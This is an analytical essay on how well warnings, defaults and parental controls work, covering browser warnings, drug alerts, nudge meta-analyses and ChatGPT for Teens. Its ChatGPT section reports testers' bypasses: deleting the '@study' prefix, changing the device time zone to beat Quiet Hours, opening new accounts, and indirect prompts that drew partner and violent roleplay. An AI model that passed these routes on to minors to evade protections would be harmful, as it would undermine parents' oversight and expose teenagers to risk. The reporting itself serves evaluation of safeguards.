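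The same caution applies to the overall fall in Chrome's click-through rate, from 70% in 2013 to 28% after the 2015 change. The 2014 redesign clearly changed decisions, because the randomized test compared layouts directly. But none of these studies could identify which warnings came from real attacks, so the amount of harm the redesign prevented is unknown. If attacks are rare, most of the people it turned back were avoiding harmless sites.

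Habituation also only partly explains the remaining overrides. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just as they encountered real warnings. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring them, and no single failure dominated. By then browsers had improved their warnings considerably, so their findings don't rule out habituation where prompts are much more frequent, as in coding agents.

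The 28% figure is more than ten years old, and Google's newest published numbers measure how often warnings appear. In October 2026, Chrome began asking users for permission before opening a public website over HTTP, the older protocol that sends data unencrypted. Before that, it put a "Not Secure" label beside the address. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people could miss the label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

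Google waited to make warnings about insecure pages the default until they would be rare. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the encrypted protocol, HTTPS, accounted for 30–45% of page loads in 2015, so a warning on every insecure page would have interrupted more than half of all page loads. By about 2020 the share was 95–99%. Google also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where attacks are harder and certificates are difficult to get. In a trial of the new default, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

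Chrome also remembers when a user approves an HTTP site and asks again only if they haven't visited it for at least two weeks. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) cites Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Users can still turn the warnings off in the settings.

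Certificate warnings could become more common for a while in 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256 cryptographic keys on March 15. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning unless the owner has installed a replacement certificate. If many owners miss the deadline, people will see warnings on familiar sites that aren't under attack, and some may get used to ignoring them.

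### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have a similar problem with false alarms. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may show an alert about an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were probably sensible. For example, a doctor may already know about an interaction and have arranged blood tests to monitor it.

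In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One interrupted doctors for every interaction. The other sorted the interactions by severity and showed the mildest ones without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, compared with 10% at the first. This fits the idea that people take alerts more seriously when fewer of them are trivial, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

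Doctors at the second hospital accepted 100% of warnings about the most severe interactions, compared with 34% at the first. This is weak evidence of how much attention they paid, because the second hospital's software would not let them continue until they had dropped one of the two drugs. Such a lock makes sense for drug combinations that are almost never justified, but it would do harm for most interactions, because doctors often have good reasons to proceed.

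### Reminders to take a break

Break reminders are harder to make effective than security warnings because they usually appear after a set amount of time, whether or not anything is wrong. A browser's security warning is about a particular site and appears when turning back would help.

TikTok's time limit for teenagers shows how little effect an overridable limit can have. In 2023 the company introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who can enter a passcode to keep watching. Internal TikTok documents, which became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, put teenagers' average use at about 108.5 minutes a day before the limit and 107 minutes with it, a reduction of 1.4%.

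OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a message asks whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can choose to keep chatting. OpenAI promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but its announcement included no evidence that they shorten sessions or improve anyone's well-being.

SB 243, a California law passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might never see the notice. The law doesn't require operators to measure whether the notices change what minors do.

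The browser evidence suggests that these reminders are likely to have small effects. Most users already know the information in them and can dismiss them with one click, and continuing is at least as easy as stopping. Google's 2014 redesign worked by making the safe choice the easy one. A chatbot could similarly end the session unless the user actively chose to continue, though this would annoy people who had a good reason to keep going and might interrupt someone in a crisis. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have a different purpose, and time spent is a poor measure of their success.

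### Friction in emotional conversations

People in distress who turn to a chatbot may be especially sensitive to friction. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined a conversation about anxiety, low mood or a relationship problem, and rated four of nine privacy and security controls. The nine included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a texted code, in addition to a password.

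Participants considered this login check about as protective as the option to delete a conversation. But the odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the chatbot were 60% lower with the login check than with the delete option. Some participants cited effort as a reason. One wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed". Another argued that "with anxiety and stress people need help immediately".

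Kwesi and colleagues conclude that the login check made people less willing to use a chatbot because it added friction in moments of vulnerability. But the published comparison is with the delete option, so the login check could have made people more willing than no control at all and still scored well below deletion. Friction also can't be the whole explanation, because the option to use the chatbot without logging in, which removes friction, scored almost as low as the login check, with odds 54% lower than for deletion.

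In their written answers, 109 participants described the login check as a source of security, and only 22 emphasized the friction. One person whose family knew their phone's password said the check would make them "want to share more". Another refused to use a chatbot with such a check because they feared it would legally link the conversations to them.

These answers are about imagined products, and people may act differently when they are upset and a login screen is blocking them. A login check also differs from a pause in the middle of a conversation, which might interrupt someone just as they are describing what is wrong. Still, the answers suggest that the same friction would reassure some people and drive others away. An optional login check would suit both groups but would protect only those who switched it on.

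## Teenagers' protections in ChatGPT

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds filters, reminders and settings to ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI turns it on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Some of the protections apply to every such account, but others work only after a parent links an account to the teenager's. Few parents have linked accounts in this way on other platforms.

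*ChatGPT for Teens* reports tests that Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, ran on teenage accounts before and after the launch. The group rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe for them. OpenAI disputes the findings. The two organizations disagree about whether the protections work and whether teenagers should be able to switch some of them off.

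### Who can undo what

OpenAI asks users their age when they create an account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 is automatically given the teen version. Common Sense Media's testers never had to prove the ages they gave, so a 14-year-old who enters an adult's birth date gets the adult version, at least at first. A teenager who answered truthfully can't edit the birth date in the settings, but can open a second account.

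To find teenagers who gave a false age, OpenAI uses *age prediction*, a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the model uses, including the topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed. If the model predicts the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version, whatever birth date the user entered. An adult can reverse this by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

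A teenager can't easily override age prediction, but some might get around it. A 17-year-old who looks older might pass a selfie check, for example. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age, so an account mistakenly verified as an adult's could stay that way.

The main content safeguard in the teen version is a setting called "Reduce sensitive content". It makes ChatGPT more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default and teenagers can't turn it off, but a linked parent may be able to. Linking accounts can therefore weaken this protection, because until then nobody in the family could turn it off. Some parents will have good reasons to turn it off, for instance if a 17-year-old is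 writing about a war.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and accepting it links their accounts and lets the parent manage some of the teenager's settings. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the default for each. Voice, image generation and the use of conversations to improve OpenAI's models are on unless the parent turns them off. Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT doesn't work, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode, are off until someone sets a schedule. Notifications about certain serious safety concerns are also on by default, but only parents with linked accounts receive them.

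| Protection | Kind | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Teen version, from stated age | Default | An adult who verifies their age |
| Teen version, from age prediction | Lock for the teenager | An adult who verifies their age |
| Reduce sensitive content | Lock for the teenager, default for a linked parent | A linked parent |
| Safety notifications | Default once accounts are linked | The parent, or the teenager by unlinking |
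| Quiet Hours | Option for the parent, then a lock for the teenager | The parent, or the teenager by unlinking |
| Study Hours | Option for the parent, then a default for the teenager | The parent, or the teenager in any chat |

Teenagers can't change a parent's settings while their accounts are linked. However, either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, so a teenager can remove the parent's controls by unlinking. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens, which probably deters many teenagers because they would have to explain themselves.

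Consumer Reports points out that a teenager can also avoid the parental controls without unlinking, by opening a new account with a different email address or using ChatGPT without logging in. The original accounts stay linked in both cases, so the parent gets no unlinking notice and might still believe that Quiet Hours are keeping the teenager off ChatGPT at night.

### Study Hours and homework reminders

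Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half from July 13 to August 17 and half from August 25 to September 28. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area. They repeated many of the same prompts in both periods to see what the launch of the teen version had changed. However, OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so differences between the two periods don't necessarily come from the teen version.

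For schoolwork, the testers used two accounts, with stated ages of 13 and 17. They gave each account 40 assignments based on an eighth-grade problem set about the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing task. Each time, they attached the assignment and asked ChatGPT to complete it.

OpenAI's tutoring feature, Study Mode, is supposed to respond to such requests with hints and questions. During Study Hours, ChatGPT turns it on by putting "@study" at the start of the teenager's message. The testers could delete this prefix and send the message to ordinary ChatGPT. They had to do so only once per chat, and no confirmation appeared. ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

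A teenager can often get the answer from Study Mode without deleting anything. ChatGPT sometimes responds to an assignment with a menu of ways to proceed that includes "Show me the answer". This menu appeared in 43% of responses on the 13-year-old's account, which had Study Hours on, and in 90% on the 17-year-old's account, where testers typed "@study" themselves. Choosing that option usually produced the answer, though ChatGPT occasionally declined to complete a whole assignment. When testers didn't choose it, ChatGPT typically guided them through the work.

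OpenAI doesn't consider it a flaw that teenagers can leave Study Hours by deleting the prefix. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it consulted education experts and teenagers, and deliberately made Study Hours flexible instead of a hard lock. Deleting the prefix would then be an override rather than a bypass. OpenAI's help pages support this account by describing Study Hours as a choice about how new conversations start, and Common Sense Media accepts that description as accurate. But Study Hours and Quiet Hours appear together in the parental controls, and a parent could easily assume that a teenager has to obey both.

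There are decent arguments for letting teenagers leave the tutoring mode. Some questions that come up during homework time aren't assignments. A student who has finished a problem may want to check the result, and one who needs the date of a battle for an essay gains little from guiding questions. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. A tutoring mode they couldn't leave would get in the way of some of that use, and might lead them to use another chatbot.

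The main argument against offering this choice is that it comes at a bad time. A student with an assignment due in 15 minutes has the strongest reason to press "Show me the answer", and may be exactly the student the parent had in mind. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, object that OpenAI's study tools sometimes leave developing learners to choose between getting an answer and learning step by step.

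OpenAI's position is more convincing for a 17-year-old than for a 13-year-old whose parent has switched on Study Hours. Common Sense Media found no difference in how ChatGPT treated the two ages in any of its tests. OpenAI could let parents decide whether their teenager can override Study Hours. Teenagers could still go elsewhere for answers, but the setting would do what the parent had chosen.

When Study Mode is off, OpenAI relies on homework reminders, which suggest turning it on if a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut. The reminder appeared in 91% of runs with Study Mode off, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it completed about 80% of them.

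That increase, from roughly 64 assignments to 80, is probably too large to be due to chance, and it went in the wrong direction. The menu may have appeared in some cases where ChatGPT would previously have held back, so that a student who insisted on an answer now always got one. A change in the model could also explain the increase. The runs used only two kinds of homework, so the result might differ for others, such as a lab report or a translation.

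The bigger limitation is that the testers always wanted the answer. Their results show that the reminder doesn't stop a student who is set on finishing quickly, but not how many students are. The reminder would be worthwhile if a third of teenagers accepted its suggestion, since it causes very little inconvenience, but it would be mostly an extra click if only 2% did. OpenAI could count how often users accept, but according to Common Sense Media, it has published no safety data for individual features.

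Quiet Hours held up better. During the scheduled period, the teenager can't open a chat, and there is no prefix to delete. But the testers got back in by changing their device's time zone. This looks like a true bypass, because a parent who schedules a closure at 10 p.m. clearly means 10 p.m. in the teenager's actual time zone. Common Sense Media recommends enforcing the parent's schedule instead of relying on the device's clock. This seems like an easy improvement, and it wouldn't remove any choice OpenAI meant to offer.

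In July, OpenAI announced that teenagers would get break reminders more often, but the testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The feature seems to track the length of a single chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing a reminder.

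### Teenagers who register as adults

All these protections depend on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager. To test age prediction, Common Sense Media created several accounts with a stated age of 19 and had testers behave like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing rides from their parents, and said outright that they were 13.

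ChatGPT acknowledged this and sometimes mentioned the user's age in its replies. But it didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask for proof of age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an article from Common Sense Media's own team, argues that OpenAI must identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving people access.

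OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals rather than a user's word, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test lasted about half that time, so it can't establish that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version. A week-old account may also be unusually hard to classify, because the signals include the account's age and pattern of use. Still, on this evidence, a 13-year-old can spend at least a week in the adult version after telling ChatGPT their age.

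OpenAI also says that users get some added content protections while it decides whether to give them the teen version, though these are weaker than the teen version's. Common Sense Media saw no change in the safeguards on its accounts. Both could be true if the interim protections affect only a few kinds of request, but then they probably do little.

There are good reasons not to act on a single message. "I'm 13" may come from a novelist drafting dialogue, a teacher trying out a worksheet or a parent typing a child's question. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so wrongly classifying even 1% as minors would restrict the product for about 10 million adults unless they sent a selfie or an ID to Persona. Some people would reasonably object to sending either, even though Persona deletes the images within seven days of verification and OpenAI never receives them.

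However, the testers provided consistent evidence over a week, not just in one message. OpenAI also emails adults whom it moves to the teen version and gives them a way to correct the error, while a 13-year-old in the adult version has little reason to report it. OpenAI promised in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) to "take the safer route" and apply teen settings when it was unsure of someone's age. It could sensibly honor this by turning on "Reduce sensitive content" as soon as a user repeatedly gives an age under 18, and waiting to apply the other restrictions until the age prediction is complete. Most adults would barely notice if this setting were turned on by mistake.

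### What held up

ChatGPT refused all requests for romantic or sexual roleplay in Common Sense Media's tests. The refusals don't depend on a parent having linked an account or a teenager leaving a setting on. ChatGPT refused just as firmly before August 18, so the launch didn't cause the refusals.

Less direct approaches sometimes worked. When a tester asked ChatGPT whether it was cheating on them, it answered as a partner. The protections against violent roleplay were also weaker. Asked to act out a family's escape from a shooting at a carnival, ChatGPT said it would keep the scene non-graphic and then wrote it, although OpenAI's rules for users under 18 exclude first-person violent roleplay even when it is non-graphic. These are failures of the safeguard itself, so they lower its efficacy, e, as defined at the start, whereas deleting "@study" lowers k, the share of people who keep a safeguard.

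OpenAI says the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company argued that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls had finished activating. This is a serious objection to the findings about parental notifications, which can take a few hours to start after accounts are linked, but it has little force against the other results. The "@study" prefix was visible on the 13-year-old's account, so Study Hours had evidently activated, and the accounts with a stated age of 19 had no parental controls to activate.

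ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose services it evaluates. Any bias from this funding would probably make the group gentler with OpenAI. But Common Sense Media is also an advocacy organization, and its overall rating reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable for children. The counts of completed assignments and accounts that were not switched are less open to interpretation.

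### How many parents link accounts

OpenAI has not published how many teenagers' accounts are linked to a parent's. Torney and Radesky listed this number among the unknowns on the day ChatGPT for Teens launched. Without it, nobody outside the company can estimate how many families benefit from Quiet Hours or safety notifications.

Similar controls on social media have had very low uptake. By the end of 2022, when Instagram's parental supervision feature was less than a year old, fewer than 10% of teenagers on the platform had it turned on, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Social Media Today. In 2024, Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate that 200,000 parents had linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts, out of 60 million daily users under 18, The Hill reported. The linked accounts were about 0.7% of that total. Discord, a chat platform popular with video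 game players, had a slightly lower rate, but it had introduced its version only in the summer of 2023.

Surveys of parents produce much higher numbers. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) describes a US survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and March 2025. It found that 51% of parents used parental controls on tablets, 47% on smartphones, 43% on laptops and 35% on game consoles.

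These percentages are compatible with the platforms' figures because they measure something else. A parent who sets a web filter or a spending limit on a phone counts as a user of parental controls, and the phone may prompt them to set these during setup. To supervise a teenager on Snapchat, a parent has to know the feature exists, open an account and get the teenager to accept an invitation, then do much the same for Instagram, Discord and ChatGPT. Parents may also overstate their use of controls in surveys, while the platforms count actual links. Linking a ChatGPT account is much more like linking a Snapchat account than setting up a phone, so the platforms' figures are probably the better guide.

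Many parents know about parental controls but don't use them. *Majority of Australian parents don't use parental controls* (Gosby, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 parents that Snapchat commissioned in June 2025. It found that 82% were aware of parental controls on online platforms and 57% didn't use them. Since only 18% were unaware of the controls, at least 39% knew about them and didn't use them. Parents of teenagers were considerably less likely to use them than parents of younger children. Some of these parents may have decided that a 16-year-old doesn't need supervision, which is a reasonable choice and not a failure of the product.

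Other parents find the controls too much trouble. *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), by Parent Zone, a British organization that works with families, found that parents could turn on controls faster than in 2023. But there were many more controls, and inconsistencies between products still confused parents and could lead them to miss important settings. In *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025), the head of the Family Online Safety Institute recalls an earlier survey in which many parents admitted asking their children to help set up the controls. A teenager who has set up the link between their ChatGPT account and a parent's presumably also knows how to remove it.

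The families who use parental controls may not be those who need them most. In the institute's 2025 survey, parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to have controls installed. The controls may have reduced screen time, but it seems at least as likely that parents who already set firm rules install controls more often. In that case, even the low uptake figures overstate the benefit, because the teenagers with linked accounts would have been at below-average risk anyway.

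An optional safeguard can achieve little if few people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of teenagers on ChatGPT have a linked parent and that these teenagers face average risk. Even a perfect parental control would prevent at most 10% of the harm it targets. An automatic filter that reaches 70% of teenagers and halves the harm among them would prevent 35%. OpenAI therefore has more to gain from finding teenagers who register as adults than from adding more settings to the parental controls.

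In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's original parental controls with a simulated teenager's account. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, Zhu found gaps in age checks, delays before controls took effect, exposure to risky content and problems with in-chat purchases. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*, the testers called the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent". The institute's members include large technology companies, and OpenAI joined in 2026, after the test.

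TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that the test came before ChatGPT for Teens and doesn't establish how the current product performs. The word "optional" in particular is now less accurate. When OpenAI introduced parental controls, it said that a teenager's account received the extra content protections after being linked to a parent's, so they could reach only families who had gone through the invitation process. OpenAI now applies them to every account that it identifies as a teenager's. Quiet Hours set by a parent and safety notifications still require the link. Some changes that a parent makes still apply only to new conversations, so a teenager can continue an old one under the previous settings.

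## Default settings: who keeps them

The effect of a protective default depends on how many people keep it and how many would have chosen the same setting anyway. The second number is easy to overlook because a company can count the people who changed the default, but not those who would have chosen the protective setting themselves.

### Ofcom's trial

*Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes an online experiment by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17. Participants scrolled through a mock social media feed. After the sixth post, they saw a pop-up with a notice that their settings had been updated and an invitation to review the changes. Those who accepted saw settings for location sharing, new connections and direct messages, all set to the most protective option. One setting, for instance, hid messages from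 people the user wasn't connected with. Participants could change any of the settings before returning to the feed.

About 75% of adults and 77% of children looked at the settings. Of those who looked, 92% kept every default, with the same rate among adults, 16- to 17-year-olds and 13- to 15-year-olds. No more than about 4% of participants changed anything in any one category. Including those who never opened the page, about 94% finished with all the protections on.

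The trial found no difference between the ages, although Ofcom had thought that teenagers might behave differently because they tend to be more sensitive to rewards and to their peers. This may be because the mock platform lacked the social features that would give teenagers a reason to change a setting. It had no messaging, participants couldn't share posts, and their friends weren't there. In real life, a 15-year-old who turns off a message filter probably wants messages from a particular person.

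The trial also gave every participant the protective defaults, so it measured how many people kept them but not how much difference they made. If 90% of people would have picked the same settings on a blank form, the defaults changed the outcome for only about 4 people in 100.

Ofcom also tried three ways of discouraging changes. One group saw a note about the risks under each category of settings, another saw the same text in a pop-up after switching something off, and a third had to save and then confirm each change. British rules already require platforms to explain the risks before a child turns off defaults like these. None of the three methods made a detectable difference, but few people changed a setting in the first place. If a message had persuaded one in five of them to keep it, the overall share of people keeping the setting would have risen by only about one percentage point,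 too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably.

An earlier Ofcom trial is more informative about the effect of a default because it varied which option was preselected. Adults signing up to a mock platform could choose a feed with all types of content or one with a reduced amount of sensitive content. When the full feed was the default, 15% switched to the reduced one. When the reduced feed was the default, 42% kept it. When neither was preselected, 24% chose the reduced feed. The protective default therefore increased use of the reduced feed by 27 percentage points compared with the opposite default, but by only 18 compared with no default. Most adults (58%) still switched away from it.

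### Why people keep defaults

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that it takes no effort. They may also read a preselected option as advice, particularly if they trust whoever selected it. A third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. *Beyond Standard Defaults* explains that people use the initial setting as their reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss that the alternative has to outweigh.

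Effort can account for the quarter of Ofcom's participants who never opened the settings. It accounts less well for the others, who had the page in front of them and, in some groups, needed very little extra effort to change a setting. Some of them may have relied on the implied advice because they didn't understand the options. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who changed nothing, 47% correctly understood what the settings did, compared with 61% of those who changed something. For adults, the figures were 64% and 76%. (People who changed a setting may also have learned what it did in the process.)

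*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested the three explanations across earlier research. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to involve effort, implied advice or a sense that the default was the status quo. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the status quo. Effort made no clear difference, but few of the studies had varied it much. It varies far more in real policies, such as Chile's, which once let people opt out of organ donation by checking a box when they renewed their identity card and later required a notarized statement. A change that large could easily matter even though the ratings didn't detect an effect of effort.

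### The size of the average effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. Each study compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in to it. Across the studies, the default moved the average by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary (Cohen's d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

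For a yes-or-no choice, a logistic model can convert d into percentages. It assumes that people's underlying inclinations follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, and that anyone above a certain point says yes. Multiplying d by π/√3, or about 1.81, gives the change in the logarithm of the odds:

ln(odds ratio) = 0.68 × 1.81 ≈ 1.23

odds ratio = e^1.23 ≈ 3.4

If 50% of people choose an option when they have to opt in, making it the default raises that share to about 77%, as the odds go from 1:1 to 3.4:1. The ends of the confidence interval give 72% and 82%. The same effect size (d) moves fewer people when most already choose the option. It would raise a 90% share to about 97%, and a 10% share to about 28%.

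The rise from 50% to 77% matches the studies that measured yes-or-no choices, in which defaults moved the share by 27 percentage points on average. But results varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular default. Of the 58 studies, 46 found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and seemed to work less well for environmental choices.

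The studies also compared opting out with opting in, which can make a default look more persuasive than it is. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a well-known organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, compared with 42% when it wasn't. When participants had to choose without any default, 79% agreed, so preselecting donation added only three points. Nearly all of the 40-point gap came from the default of not donating, which left many willing people unregistered. White adds that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than these early studies.

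### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option available. Others include reminders, clearer labels and messages about what most people do. Researchers disagree sharply about whether nudges work on average, and some of the objections apply to defaults.

The disagreement centers on *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021). After a correction, it covered 447 effects from more than 200 studies, with an average effect size of d = 0.43. The original version put the average for defaults alone at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, but didn't adjust their main estimate for it.

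Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how publication bias might work, and the average effect fell almost to zero.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
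| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |

Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn object to both averages. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up some of the studies behind the numbers. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served 50% more. The smallest, −0.24, came from an experiment that put a menu's vegetarian dishes in a separate section. Averaging these two results wouldn't help anyone predict what a third nudge would do, even after correcting for publication bias.

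In *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, September 2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack raised a different problem. About 91% of the published effects are positive, but the corrected averages are near zero because the models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve is centered near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, and most of those failures must have gone unpublished. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which most nudges do a little good, a few do a lot, and not many backfire. Schimmack analyzed only the positive results, with a method that doesn't assume symmetry, and estimated their average effect at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

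Schimmack is right that an average near zero doesn't mean that every nudge fails, and Maier and colleagues also accept that some might work. But the 0.37 figure averages only results that came out positive, so a designer shouldn't expect it from a new nudge, whose result may not be positive. Even if true effects were spread evenly around zero, the positive half would have a positive average.

The case for defaults is stronger than the case for nudges in general. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found corrected averages close to zero, but named defaults as an exception. Simmons and colleagues accept that defaults have large effects on organ donation. *Framing the Default*, by contrast, treats the reanalyses as showing no effect for the 223 defaults among the 447 nudges. Maier and colleagues' published table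 doesn't support this. It groups defaults with other changes to the structure of a choice, and the evidence for that group was inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for the group rose to 0.23, and the data favored an effect over no effect by about three to one.

Szaszi and colleagues used trim and fill, a method of correcting for missing studies, on nudges in general, and the average effect fell to 0.08. When Jachimowicz and colleagues used it on defaults, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to publish another demonstration of an effect everyone expects. The rise is some reassurance, but such methods are unreliable when results vary as much as these do. It seems very likely that defaults change many choices, but much less certain that 0.68 is the right average.

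### Browser choice screens

Most of these studies measured one-off choices, often hypothetical ones. A change in European law made it possible to observe the effect of weakening a default in products that people use every day. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show phone users a list of web browsers to choose from, instead of only presetting Safari or Chrome.

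Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, measured the effect on Mozilla's Firefox browser by comparing its daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. They adjusted for each country's usual level of use and for weekly changes common to all the countries, then attributed any extra growth in the EU after March 2024 to the new rule.

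From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones and other Apple devices in the EU than it would otherwise have had, and 12% more on Android. The increase on Apple devices began in the first month, but there was no detectable effect on Android at first.

The difference probably has a lot to do with who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they opened Safari, and later again to those who still had Safari as their default. The first version had a "Not Now" button, which Apple then removed. Google showed the screen mainly on new or reset phones, so most Android users didn't see it until they replaced their phones. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw it. Exposure may not explain the whole difference, because Apple also gives a newly chosen browser Safari's place in the row of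 icons at the bottom of the home screen, while Chrome usually keeps its place on Android.

On Apple devices, for every 100 people who would have used Firefox anyway, about 113 more used it after the law took effect. Apparently, most people willing to use Firefox hadn't been using it before then. A default product's popularity can therefore be a poor guide to what its users would choose.

But some of the newcomers may not have preferred Firefox. The screen lists browsers in random order, so someone who doesn't care may pick Firefox almost arbitrarily and then keep it as their default for the same reasons they used to keep Safari. The data cover only Firefox, so it is unclear which browsers lost users, and they count devices instead of following individuals. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the paper's authors, although the size and timing of the change on Apple devices make it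 hard to attribute to chance.

A choice screen seems fair for browsers, where a user who picks badly loses little. Replacing a protective default with one would leave fewer people protected. In Ofcom's trial with adults, fewer people ended up with the safer feed when they had to choose than when it was preselected. Whether steering people toward the safer feed is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, which Ofcom didn't measure.

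### When people want something else

Defaults tend to fail when people strongly want something different. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the meta-analysis team, contrasts search engines with environmental choices. Few people care deeply which search engine they use, and Google pays Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default. People often hold strong and conflicting views about the environment, so more of them will reject a default that adds a carbon-offset charge to a flight. This plausibly explains the pattern in the meta-analysis, but the studies it combined hadn't measured how strongly participants felt. A more recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

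Ofcom's trials fit this explanation. Keeping the default settings for location, connections and messages had no downside for participants on a mock platform, and only about 6% changed them. Most adults rejected a default feed with less sensitive content, which hid posts they might want to see.

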